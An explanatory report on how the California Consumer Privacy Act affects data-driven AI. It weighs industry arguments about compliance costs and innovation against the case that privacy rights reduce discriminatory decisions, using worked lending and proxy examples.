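# The California Consumer Privacy Act and data-driven AI: innovation costs and protection from discrimination

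## What the law gives consumers and asks of businesses

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is a state law that lets Californians see the data businesses hold on them, delete or correct it, and stop its sale. Legislators passed it in 2018 in response to the trade in personal data, and artificial intelligence was not their main concern. But the law governs purchase records, locations and browsing histories, and machine-learning systems use the same kinds of data to estimate from past cases how a new case will turn out. Businesses use these systems to set prices, screen job applicants and grant loans, so changing the supply of data may change those decisions too. People who study the law disagree about how. Some expect costlier AI, and some expect fairer decisions. Others think that missing data makes decisions less fair, or that control over data makes people more willing to share it.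 Much depends on whom the law covers and which data it exempts.

### From a ballot campaign to a statute

In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, began a campaign for a privacy initiative, a proposed law that goes to a direct vote if enough Californians sign for it. More than 629,000 people signed, according to the findings in Californians for Consumer Privacy's *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*. Recording Law's *What Is CCPA?* (2026) reports that Mactaggart then withdrew the initiative in a deal with legislators, who enacted a statute in its place. The governor approved that statute, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), on 28 June 2018, and consumers could use their new rights from 1 January 2020.

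Mactaggart's group went back to the voters in November 2020 with Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which won 56% of the vote. The CPRA amended the 2018 act, adding a right to correct data and a right to limit the use of sensitive data. It also created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency ("the Agency"), which now calls itself CalPrivacy. The Agency writes the detailed rules and enforces them, according to CalPrivacy's *Laws and regulations*. The state Attorney General also enforces the law, and BakerHostetler's *California Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes both enforcers as increasingly active. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches.

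Proposition 24 also lets the legislature amend the law by simple majority, but only in ways that further the measure's purpose of protecting privacy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on deletion, calls this "a floor and not a ceiling." Legislators have since tightened the law, while a business lobby that wants it loosened faces a much harder task.

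### Who has to comply

A "consumer" in this law is any resident of California, so a job applicant or a tenant counts as much as a shopper does. A "business" is a for-profit organisation that does business in the state, decides why and how to process personal information, and meets at least one of three tests:

- its annual gross revenue exceeds $26.625 million;
- in the course of a year it buys, sells or shares personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households;
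- it earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

These definitions are in section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) reprints. The revenue threshold was originally $25 million, and Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024) reports the inflation adjustment that raised it to the present figure. The next adjustment is due on 1 January 2027. The law can apply to companies located outside California, as the law firm Jackson Lewis points out.

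The CPRA raised the record-count threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 and stopped counting devices. A firm meets that threshold only through records it buys, sells or shares. A young company with $10 million in revenue that trains models on its own users' records and does not pass them on therefore falls outside the CCPA, however many users it has. Government bodies and many non-profits also fall outside it.

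"Personal information" is broad. It means information that can reasonably be linked to a particular person or household, and the statute's list runs from names and internet addresses to purchase histories, browsing, location, and employment records. It includes inferences. If a retailer's software guesses from someone's shopping that she is short of money, the guess is personal information just as the receipts are. (The list of formats even includes AI systems that can output personal information.)

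### The rights

A consumer can file a request to know what information a business holds about her. The business must disclose the kinds of sources the information came from, the purposes for collecting it, and the kinds of third parties that received it, along with the specific pieces of information if she asks for them. She can also ask the business to correct errors. Under rules in force since January 2026, a business that got the wrong data from someone else must either name that source to her or tell the source to fix it, according to CalPrivacy's guide to the changes.

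The right to delete in section 1798.105 has covered only data that a business collected from the consumer, so the business could keep anything it bought about her from others. For example, a retailer that knew a customer's address from her orders and her estimated income from a data broker (a firm that trades in data on people it has no direct dealings with) could delete the address and keep the income estimate. Senate Bill 923, which the governor signed on 27 September 2026, extends the right to third-party data from 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The business may still keep a suppression list, with just enough data to recognise the person and discard her records when they reappear in purchased data.

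Businesses can still refuse to delete data that they need for fraud prevention, peer-reviewed research or legal duties, according to CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce also asked that a business be treated as having deleted third-party data if it only stopped processing the data for non-exempt purposes. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that voters had enacted deletion and opting out as separate rights, and that a firm still holds the data it has stopped selling.

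The right to opt out bears most directly on the data trade. A consumer can tell a business not to sell or share her personal information. Under this law, selling means passing the information to a third party for something of value, and sharing means passing it on for advertising based on her activity across different sites. But for children under 16, the business needs permission before it sells the information. Consumers can avoid repeating an opt-out request by using an opt-out preference signal, a browser or device setting that sends the request to every site they visit. Every browser must offer one from 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*.

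After a consumer opts out, a business can still use their data. It can also give the data to a contractor that works on its behalf, provided the contract forbids the contractor to sell the data or use it for other purposes. For example, a shop that hires an outside firm to build its pricing model can keep sending that firm the purchase records of customers who have opted out.

Some data gets extra protection as "sensitive personal information". The list in CalPrivacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) includes:

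- government identity numbers, and account log-ins with their passwords;
- precise location;
- racial or ethnic origin, immigration status, religious beliefs and union membership;
- the contents of private messages;
- genetic data, neural data, and biometric data that a business uses to identify someone;
- data on health, sex life or sexual orientation;
- the personal information of anyone the business knows to be under 16.

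Consumers can limit a business to certain necessary uses of their sensitive personal information. The limit applies only if someone requests it, and a business that keeps to the permitted uses need not offer the option, under the rule reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Limit Use and Disclosure of Sensitive Personal Information*. In 2026 legislators passed a bill to ban the sale and sharing of sensitive information outright, but the governor vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes the governor as calling the categorical ban "a step too far".

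### Retaliation is not discrimination

Section 1798.125 also forbids businesses from punishing consumers for using their rights, for instance by refusing them service or charging them more. A price difference is still lawful if it reasonably relates to the value of the consumer's data, so a shop can run a loyalty scheme that trades discounts for purchase records. The Agency's regulations put this rule under the confusing heading "Non-discrimination". The statute's own heading, listed in the table of contents on Prighter's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, more clearly calls it a right of "No Retaliation".

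The rule in section 1798.125 does not address discrimination by race, sex or age. A lender that charges Black borrowers more than white borrowers of equal risk breaches civil-rights law, such as the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but not section 1798.125. The CCPA treats race as a kind of data, listing it as both personal information and sensitive personal information. If the rights above protect anyone from a discriminatory decision, they do so indirectly, by changing what the decision-maker knows.

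### Using data only for its purpose

Section 7002 of the regulations requires that whatever a business collects, uses, keeps or shares be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a legitimate purpose. Unlike the rights described so far, this duty applies even if no consumer takes action.

A purpose qualifies if it is the one for which the business collected the data and it matches what consumers would reasonably expect, or if it is another purpose that the business disclosed and that is compatible with the context of collection. For any other purpose, the business needs consent, and agreement to general terms of use does not count. Consumers' expectations depend on factors such as their relationship with the business, the kind of data, and how clearly the business explained its purpose. For example, CalPrivacy says that users of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location.

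A business with a legitimate purpose must still limit the data it collects. It has to consider the minimum data the purpose needs, the harm the processing might do, and any safeguards, such as encryption or automatic deletion, that would reduce the harm.

It is uncertain how far this restricts AI training. In a closely relevant example from the regulations, a company stores people's files in the cloud and then uses them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service, a use only weakly linked to what its customers expected. But the statute lists "internal research for technological development" as an accepted business purpose, and the compatibility test counts being on that list as one factor. A shop that trains a model on its own sales data to forecast how much stock it needs probably faces little risk, while one that uses the same data to build a credit-scoring product for other companies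 is much closer to the facial recognition example.

### What falls outside the law

Two exemptions work by definition: the data does not count as personal information in the first place.

Public information is the larger of these. It covers government records, information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made public, and information that the consumer disclosed to someone without restricting the audience. The last category includes much of what people put online, but not posts restricted to friends or biometric data that a business collects without the person's knowledge. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection slightly overstate its reach when they complain that it lets businesses keep any data they scrape from the internet. Senate Bill 435 would have removed this category from the definition, but an Assembly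 committee held the bill back in August 2026.

The law also excludes deidentified data if the business takes reasonable measures to keep the data from being linked to a person or household, publicly commits not to reidentify it, and binds every recipient by contract to the same rules. Deleting names is not enough if the remaining columns still identify a person. A company that meets these conditions can train a model on the records without having to answer any requests from the people in them.

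Other exemptions cover data governed by older laws. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and a state counterpart cover medical records held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit reports, the files that companies compile to judge people for credit, jobs or insurance. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, covers data that banks and other lenders collect when providing financial services. Under the statute's current wording, quoted in the Vermont Legislature's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026), only the CCPA's section on data breaches applies to credit reports and this financial data.

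TrueVault's *Exemptions* stresses that these exemptions cover particular data and activities rather than whole companies. The credit-report exemption applies only to the extent that the federal act regulates the activity and authorises the use. The CCPA does not require a bank to delete its borrowers' loan files, but it may well require the bank to delete data about a visitor who browsed its website, saw its advertisements and never applied for anything.

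### Training a model and using it

To see where these rights could touch an AI system, it helps to separate two operations that both get called "using data".

Suppose a lender has the files of 50,000 past borrowers. Each file records what the lender knew when it made the loan and whether the borrower later repaid. Logistic regression, a simple model, gives each fact known at the time of the loan a weight, adds the weighted facts into a score z, and turns the score into a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). To train the model, a computer starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the outcome for every past borrower, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustments stop helping. The trained model is a short list of numbers, and the lender can run it without the 50,000 files. Neural networks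 have millions or billions of weights, but they learn in broadly the same way.

To use the model, the lender puts a new applicant's data into the trained formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produced z = −3 + 2d + 0.3b, where d is the share of income that goes on debt payments and b is the number of things the person bought on instalments last month. An applicant with d = 0.4 and b = 4 gets a score of −1 and an estimated default risk of 27%. If the lender refuses everyone above 20%, she gets no loan. If the lender cannot see her purchases and fills in the average, b = 1, her estimated risk falls to 13% and she gets the loan. For an applicant with the same debts and no instalment purchases, filling in the average raises the estimate from 10% to 13%.

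The effect of a deletion therefore depends on whether the data is used to train the model or to make a decision about the person. Removing one borrower's file before training takes away one row in 50,000 and barely changes the model's weights, unless many similar people do the same. Removing an applicant's purchases from the data the lender uses to assess her can reverse the decision without changing the model. The Agency's regulations treat training as a separate activity and define it to include adjusting an algorithm's parameters. Businesses must comply with separate rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

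### One shopper's purchases

The applicant in this example, Ana, lives in Fresno and bought her four items online from a furniture chain large enough to fall under the CCPA.

She has all the rights described above in her dealings with the chain. She can see her purchase history, correct an order that was not hers, and ask for deletion, though the chain may keep what it needs for legal duties such as keeping tax records. If her browser sends an opt-out preference signal, the chain may not sell the history, but it can still use it to train its own pricing model. Only a deletion request made before the training run, or the purpose limits in section 7002, could prevent that.

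Ana does nothing, and the chain sells her history to a data broker. The broker merges it with her address, her browsing and the public deed to her house, and infers that she has a "stretched budget". She has probably never heard of the broker, which makes it hard to use her rights against it. Her rights to know, to correct and to opt out already cover data that a business got from third parties. The ordinary right to delete won't cover such data until January 2027, but a separate state law, the Delete Act of 2023, already gives her a way to make brokers delete it. The broker can keep the deed either way, because it is a public record.

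Then Ana applies for a loan, and the lender buys a report on her from the broker. Federal law treats a broker that supplies data for judging someone's eligibility for credit as a credit reporting agency, so the CCPA's credit-report exemption covers both the broker and the lender in this transaction. Ana therefore cannot use the CCPA to have the instalment purchases deleted from the report. Federal law instead lets her dispute errors and requires the lender to tell her if the report counted against her. But the report lists the four purchases accurately, so disputing them would not get them removed.

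The CCPA's consumer rights don't apply to the lender's own records either. Ana's application and the files of the 50,000 earlier borrowers used to train the model are financial data under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, so those borrowers cannot use the CCPA to have their files deleted from the training set. The only CCPA right that could have changed the decision about Ana was the one she had at the furniture chain, before the first sale of her data.

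## The case that the law makes data-driven AI costlier

Each of Ana's rights creates work for the furniture chain. Someone has to check that a request comes from her, find her records in several databases, and correct or delete them. If the chain also trains a pricing model on its sales, it has to track which records it may use for training. Business groups argue that this work makes data-driven AI more expensive to build, and that California will end up with less of it.

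The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, has pressed this argument hardest. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank, shares it. Governor Gavin Newsom took up part of it in April 2025, while the Agency was drafting rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), roughly software that makes decisions about people in place of a human. He wrote to the Agency's board that the rules could "impose substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better*, a critical commentary from the privacy group EPIC, quotes his fear for the state's "enduring dominance in technological innovation". Jake Snow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told KQED that the letter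 repeated industry talking points.

The argument is that AI systems need data, and the law makes data costlier to use. Much of the compliance cost is the same for small and large firms, and unclear rules lead firms to put off investing. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over and fewer lawyers to interpret the rules.

### From data to a costlier model

The CCPA could raise the cost of training a model to a given accuracy by making records scarcer and harder to handle. Some people delete their data or stop its sale, and the business still has to know where each remaining record came from and how it may use that record.

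In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo that CalChamber commissioned, Genest and Williams (2024) add that people who opt out may differ from those who don't in ways the business cannot see. A model trained on the remaining records would then give skewed results, even if there were plenty of them.

How much the law raises the cost of AI depends on how much training data it covers. In its comments to the Agency, CalChamber (2025) pointed out that much of the data for training ADMT comes from publicly available datasets, which the CCPA does not cover. CalChamber wanted the Agency to drop its draft rules on training, but the same fact weakens the claim that the law makes training data expensive. The claim is more plausible for a retailer or an advertising company that trains on customers' purchases and locations than for a developer that trains on the open web.

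### Costs that small firms cannot spread

A company needs legal advice, a privacy notice and a procedure for checking identities whether it has ten thousand customers or ten million. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019), a study for the state Attorney General, puts the legal fees alone at $50,000 to $1 million, based on informal consultations.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's own figures for its newest rules show the same pattern. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official form for the final rules, puts the annual cost at $16,377 for a small business and $20,431 for a typical business. The small business pays 80% as much, but that is a far larger share of its revenue. The annual cost is 1.6% of revenue for a small business with $1 million in revenue and 0.04% for a typical business with $50 million.

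The 2019 estimates support the argument less clearly. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2019) reports initial costs of around $50,000 for firms with fewer than 20 employees and an average of $2 million for firms with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee at a firm of 10, about $4,000 at a firm of 501, and $1,000 at a firm of 2,000. Total costs grow with the size of the business, so only part of them is fixed.

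ICLE adds that small businesses gain a lot from AI tools but lack the legal teams to work out which rules apply. It cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of small businesses had adopted AI for purposes such as marketing and customer communications. But most small businesses fall outside the CCPA, and using a chatbot to write advertisements does not bring them under it. The Agency counts 52,326 businesses affected by its rules, of which between 6,915 and 27,659 are small. The higher figure equals its count of all businesses that the law covers only because they trade in data.

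Small firms have to comply only if they deal in personal information on a large scale. These include some AI developers, such as a ten-person start-up that trains a model on records it has bought. The threshold of 100,000 consumers gives such a start-up a reason to limit its data to fewer people than that.

### Waiting for clear rules

ICLE and CalChamber objected to how the Agency first defined ADMT. The November 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing output that is a key factor in the decision. ICLE warned that a basic spreadsheet analysis might qualify. The draft exempted tools such as calculators and spellcheckers, but only if nobody used them to make or substantially facilitate decisions, which CalChamber called circular. ICLE also expected researchers to pass up promising work if they could not tell whether the rules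 applied to experiments.

Uncertainty about the final rules can stop a project that is worth doing. In a hypothetical example, a recruitment company can build a screening model for $1 million. The model will earn $1.5 million if the rules are lenient and $0.7 million if they are strict, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the company builds now, it gains $0.1 million on average. If it waits for the final text and builds only under lenient rules, it gains $0.5 million half the time, or $0.25 million on average. The company therefore does better by waiting, and nobody can use the model in the meantime.

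The same example implies that most of the deterrent should disappear once the rules are final. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025) explains that the Agency adopted them in July 2025 and defined automated decisionmaking technology as only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. Much of what ICLE and CalChamber wrote therefore concerns draft versions that never took effect.

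Doubts about whether the rules are lawful may last longer. CalChamber argued that the Agency had exceeded its powers because the CPRA contains no mention of artificial intelligence. It also argued that the notices businesses must give about ADMT amount to compelled speech under the First Amendment. Alastair Mactaggart, who started the original privacy campaign and was on the Agency's board by 2025, worried at a board meeting that industry lawsuits could overwhelm its small staff with paperwork.

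ICLE also predicts that companies will move research and development to other states, but this is the weakest part of its case. A company that moves its engineers to Texas and keeps its Californian customers still has the same duties under the CCPA. It would have to leave the Californian market to escape them. Genest and Williams expect some out-of-state firms to leave, which would give consumers less choice and higher prices, but they do not estimate how many.

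### The $55 billion estimate

The largest official estimate, from the 2019 study by Roland-Holst and colleagues, is that businesses would spend up to $55 billion initially to comply with the 2018 act. That is 1.8% of the state's annual output, according to *California Estimates $55 Billion Initial Cost for State Businesses to Comply* (2019), a press release from the ANA, an advertisers' trade group.

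The total is so high mainly because it covers so many businesses. The study gave a range of 15,643 to 570,066 covered businesses, and Datanami's *Price Tag for CCPA Compliance* (2019) reports that the $55 billion assumes that about 75% of California's businesses must comply. With 570,066 businesses, the cost averages about $96,000 each. The 2018 act did apply broadly, because devices counted towards its original threshold of 50,000 a year. A website that passed its visitors' data to advertisers could reach that with 137 new devices a day.

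The CPRA has since narrowed that test, and the Agency's current count of 52,326 businesses is less than a tenth of the 2019 maximum. The $55 billion figure therefore does not apply to the current law, although the cost may have fallen less steeply than the number of businesses because those still covered are probably larger on average.

The cost per business is also in doubt. Roland-Holst and colleagues cite a survey of companies with more than 500 employees, in which 81% of those that expected to have to comply planned to spend less than $1 million. This is hard to reconcile with an average of $2 million unless a few companies spend very large sums. Datanami also notes that many Californian companies had already paid for similar systems to comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

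Roland-Holst and colleagues separately estimated the cost of the Attorney General's regulations under the act at $467 million to $16.5 billion over ten years. ICLE's *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* cites both the $55 billion and the $16.5 billion figures and argues that the true costs are higher.

None of these figures measures the law's effect on AI. The study sorts costs into legal advice, staff procedures, technology for answering requests, and business changes such as new contracts. The cost of changing how a company trains its models would count as a business change, as would the cost of renegotiating with a mailing contractor.

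### What the Agency expected its new rules to cost

In 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency itself estimated in its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* that a package of new rules, including those on ADMT, would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion a year after that. After the Agency narrowed the rules in 2025, it reduced its ten-year estimate from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

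| Part of the package | First year (2024 estimate) | Ten years (final estimate) | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.1 billion | $3.44 billion | 71% |
| Risk assessments | $0.2 billion | $0.62 billion | 13% |
| ADMT | $0.8 billion | $0.45 billion | 9% |
| Updates to older rules | $0.4 billion | $0.33 billion | 7% |
| Total | $3.5 billion | $4.83 billion | 100% |

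Most of this money has little to do with AI. A cybersecurity audit checks how a business handles passwords, detects intruders and trains its staff, and even a company that has never trained a model may need one. Risk assessments, in which a business weighs the privacy risks of certain uses of data against the benefits, are partly about AI, since training a decision system can require one. The ADMT rules also extend beyond AI, because they apply to any computation that replaces a human decision. They cover a landlord's program that rejects every applicant below a fixed income, even though the program has learned nothing from data.

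If the full cost of the ADMT rules and the risk assessments were counted as a cost of AI, it would be 22% of the final total, or about $1.1 billion over ten years. The Agency expects 5,233 businesses to have to comply with the ADMT rules, at an average cost of about $86,000 over the decade. It based that business count, a tenth of the businesses the law covers, on what it calls its "knowledge and expertise" rather than on a survey.

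Part of the fall in the total also comes from new assumptions rather than lighter duties. The Agency first assumed that only businesses already using a recognised security framework would need 30% fewer hours for the audits. It then applied that reduction to every business, reasoning that existing law already requires reasonable security.

### What the consultants found missing

Genest and Williams reviewed the 2024 estimate for CalChamber and concluded that it was far too low. Some of their objections are about accounting. The Agency left out companies without employees in California, though such companies must comply if they meet the law's thresholds. It also counted hourly wages but not health insurance, pensions or payroll taxes. Genest and Williams estimate that using pay rates 30% higher would add more than $1 billion to the estimate.

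Their more important objection is that the Agency's cost estimate for the ADMT rules covers the programming of notices and opt-out forms but omits the effect on how businesses work. A business that lets people opt out of an automated decision has to hire and train staff to make that decision instead. It also has to answer questions about how the software reached its results.

The Agency estimated continuing ADMT costs at $125 million to $250 million a year. That range is 15% to 30% of the first-year cost, the same percentages it used for audits and risk assessments. The Agency seems to have applied one rule of thumb to all three, without working out the cost of running a manual process alongside an automated one. Genest and Williams are right that running both could be the larger cost. It could also be small, since few people may opt out, and the final rules let many businesses offer an appeal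 to a human instead of an opt-out.

In the memo, Genest and Williams mainly object that the assessment doesn't analyze the effect on innovation. California law requires an assessment of this kind to consider how a regulation affects "the incentives for innovation in products, materials, or processes". The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years. By Genest and Williams's rough calculation, the same rise in California would be worth $400 billion a year by 2036, so rules that prevented even a small fraction of AI adoption would cost tens of billions a year.

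That calculation shows how large the stakes might be, but it does not estimate the rules' effect. The rules would cost $10 billion a year only if they prevented 2.5% of all the gains from AI in California, including gains from coding assistants, drug discovery and warehouse robots, which mostly make no decisions about consumers. The memo gives no reason to expect 2.5% rather than 0.1%. Its best example is medical research, where a project's benefits are uncertain and the risk of a data breach is easier to quantify, so a formal weighing of the two might count against the project.

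The Agency addresses innovation in a few sentences of its final form. It concedes that high initial costs will temporarily discourage covered businesses from making other investments, but predicts that they will respond to the restrictions by innovating, for example with technology that needs less personal information. It does not quantify either effect.

The California Department of Finance (2024) accepted most of the Agency's method but questioned its projections for the wider economy, which showed total investment in California falling by 5.5% in 2027 and then rising by nearly 36% by 2036. The department asked the Agency to explain why privacy rules would have such large effects in either direction.

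When the board adopted the rules, CalChamber (2025) called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and cited its forecast of lost jobs. On its final form, the Agency projected a loss of 92,000 jobs in 2028 but a gain of 358,000 in 2037. Distrust of the model is a reason to doubt both projections.

### A benefit made of avoided cybercrime

The Agency compares the $4.8 billion in costs with $282 billion in benefits over ten years. All of these benefits are savings to businesses from the cybercrime that audits and risk assessments would prevent.

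According to Genest and Williams's reconstruction, the Agency based the first version of this figure on a forecast that reported cybercrime losses in California would reach $105.2 billion in 2036. It multiplied this by five, assuming that only a fifth of losses get reported, and took 12.6% of the result as the saving from its rules, which gives $66.3 billion for 2036 alone.

Genest and Williams found a mistake in the forecast. To get a yearly growth rate, the Agency divided the total growth in losses since 2016 by the number of years, and then compounded that rate into the future. For one type of fraud, in which criminals send emails posing as a colleague or supplier, this gave 44.8% a year. But losses from that fraud had grown about 4.6-fold by 2023, and 44.8% compounded over those seven years would have made them grow 13-fold. The right rate is 24.3%. With similar corrections throughout,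 reported losses in 2036 fall to $9.2 billion and the saving to $6.7 billion. (The memo's own inputs multiply out to $5.8 billion, a difference too small to matter here.)

The Agency does not appear to have made the correction. Its final estimate for the tenth year, which moved to 2037, is $111 billion. That is 67% more than the old figure for 2036, close to the disputed 66% growth rate for corporate data breaches.

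Even with the mistake corrected, the benefit of $6.7 billion in a single year is more than the Agency expects the rules to cost in ten. The costs would exceed the benefits only if the 12.6% were also wrong. Genest and Williams trace that figure to an IBM report on what makes data breaches more expensive, such as a shortage of security staff, and see no clear connection to the audits that the rules require. They also point to a study in the Agency's own bibliography that found no evidence that better security audits led to fewer successful attacks, and the counted benefit would be zero if the audits prevented no crime.

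The dispute over cybercrime has little bearing on AI, because the Agency attributes none of the $282 billion in benefits to the ADMT rules. Its estimates give those rules a cost of $448 million and no monetary benefit. The Agency's final form lists "reduced discrimination" as a benefit to consumers but gives it no value. According to the 2024 summary, the Agency could not find the information to quantify such benefits reliably. The official figures therefore omit the two most disputed effects, which are the AI products that businesses might not build and the unfair decisions that people might avoid.

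### Conflicting state laws and the federal response

CalChamber and ICLE also object to how California's rules combine with those of other states. ICLE counts 45 states that considered AI bills in 2024. A company that sells a hiring tool nationwide may have to prepare different notices, assessments and opt-outs for different states. CalChamber complained, for example, that the draft required businesses to submit risk assessments every year, while other states require them only on request.

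The Agency addressed some of these complaints. Under the final rules, a business can reuse a risk assessment it wrote for Colorado if it adds anything else California requires. A company can also apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, though it would then give customers in other states more than their laws require. This works unless two laws contradict each other. ICLE raises that possibility for medical AI, which the federal Food and Drug Administration also regulates, but identifies no actual contradiction.

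Many businesses would prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws, an effect known as pre-emption. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides a state law if the two conflict or if Congress has reserved the whole field for itself. Mactaggart worried in 2025 that strict Californian rules would send Silicon Valley's lobbyists to Washington to ask for such a law.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In exchange, the largest AI developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer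 Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The draft might leave most of the CCPA in place even if Congress passed it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as overriding state laws on AI development. The CCPA's rights to delete data or stop its sale apply whether or not anyone is developing AI, and its ADMT rules mostly govern how a business uses a finished system. The duty to assess risks before training such a system looks more likely to be overridden.

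The dispute over federal pre-emption was still open at the end of 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has fought every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and contends that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to survive November's midterm elections, though she thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Businesses that use ADMT must comply with California's rules from 1 January 2027, whether or not the dispute is settled by then.

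## The case that the law protects people from discriminatory decisions

None of these cost estimates includes the value of fairer decisions. Schneider notes in *Analogous Wrongs* that privacy scholars and activists often name discrimination as one of the dangers privacy law should guard against. They hope a law like the CCPA will make unfair treatment harder, because a business cannot hold a fact against someone if it never learns it.

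Anti-discrimination law mostly works after the harm, when a rejected applicant sues, but a privacy rule can work before the decision is made. Jessica Roberts, a legal scholar, argued in *Protecting Privacy to Prevent Discrimination* (2015) that the two kinds of law can support each other. Her main example, according to a review in Jotwell, is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a federal law that restricts how employers and health insurers obtain and use genetic information. Roberts concedes that race and sex are often obvious when people meet, so she expects privacy to help most with less visible traits such as age, religion or national origin. But when software scores online applications, nobody sees the applicants in person, so the theory may apply more widely there.

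In *Antidiscriminatory Privacy*, Ignacio Cofone, another legal scholar, asks when this kind of protection succeeds. He summarises the article in *How Privacy Rules Can Prevent Discrimination* (2019), a post for CIAJ, a Canadian legal institute. He argues that preventing discrimination is better than compensating for it, and that blocking information also works against biases decision-makers don't know they have. He adds that it can help groups that no anti-discrimination statute lists. His example of success is the orchestra audition held behind a curtain, where the judges cannot favour men because they cannot see who is playing.

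When musicians audition behind a curtain, the judges have little to go on except the music. Most decision-makers also have proxies, which are facts that stand in for the hidden one. An employer who removes applicants' sex from their files but leaves their first names achieves very little.

### A lender that works out ethnicity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five of a lender's applicants belongs to an ethnic minority. The odds that any one applicant belongs to it are then 1 to 4. The lender buys shopping records from a data broker and sees that an applicant uses a grocery chain where half of the minority shops, but only 5% of everyone else. Minority applicants are ten times as likely to shop there, so the odds rise to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. Location records then show weekly visits to a neighbourhood that 60% of the minority and 10% of other people visit that often. The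 odds rise another sixfold, to 60 to 4, or 94%. (Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that shopping and location are unrelated within each group.)

A lender could do this calculation on purpose and charge the minority more, but more often nobody would need to do it. If minority borrowers defaulted more in the past, perhaps because earlier lenders charged them higher rates, a model trained on those loans can learn to give lower scores to customers of the grocery chain.

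Opting out of data sales removes proxies. If the applicant had told the grocery chain not to sell her purchase data, the lender would have only her location, and its estimate would be 60%. If she had also opted out with the phone app that sold her location, the estimate would be 20%, the same as for any applicant. For data that brokers already hold, one request through a state website reaches more than 575 brokers, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026).

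If she does nothing, the sales continue and the lender can be 94% sure that she belongs to the minority. Even if she does everything right, the lender still has her name, because the CCPA does not let her leave it off a loan application. Suppose 70% of the minority and 2% of other people have surnames from a certain list. If hers is on the list, the odds that she belongs to the minority rise from 1:4 to 35:4, a probability of about 90%.

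Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, argues that hiding protected traits from an algorithm will rarely protect anyone, since other data will act as proxies. He would instead have developers alter the training data to resemble what it might have been without past inequality. To do that, developers need to know which people belong to which group, and a strict privacy rule would hide that information. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination*, likewise consider a ban on obvious proxies ineffective.

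Removing the best proxies can still reduce the harm. If the lender can't see ethnicity and instead marks down everyone who uses the grocery chain, then out of 1,000 applicants it penalises 100 of the 200 in the minority, rather than all 200, along with 40 of the 800 others. Cofone distinguishes proxies that narrow discrimination to part of a group from those that widen it to more people, and he worries most about proxies that transfer it to a different protected group. FPF's *Award-Winning Papers* describes his example of employers who became more likely to reject Black applicants once they could no longer ask about criminal records, a result that critics of privacy rules often cite.

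### Limiting the use of sensitive data

Ethnic origin and precise location both count as sensitive personal information, so the applicant can tell the phone app to use her location only for what the service needs, such as giving directions. She can make the same request to a broker that has labelled her with a probable ethnicity. The right is useful because it covers location, which can serve as a proxy for ethnicity, as well as ethnicity itself.

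It does not cover her grocery purchases, because purchase histories are ordinary personal information, so the lender's estimate would still be 71%. A shopping record can also reveal a pregnancy or an illness about as well as a medical file can, so a list of sensitive categories offers weak protection against a model that can infer such facts from other data.

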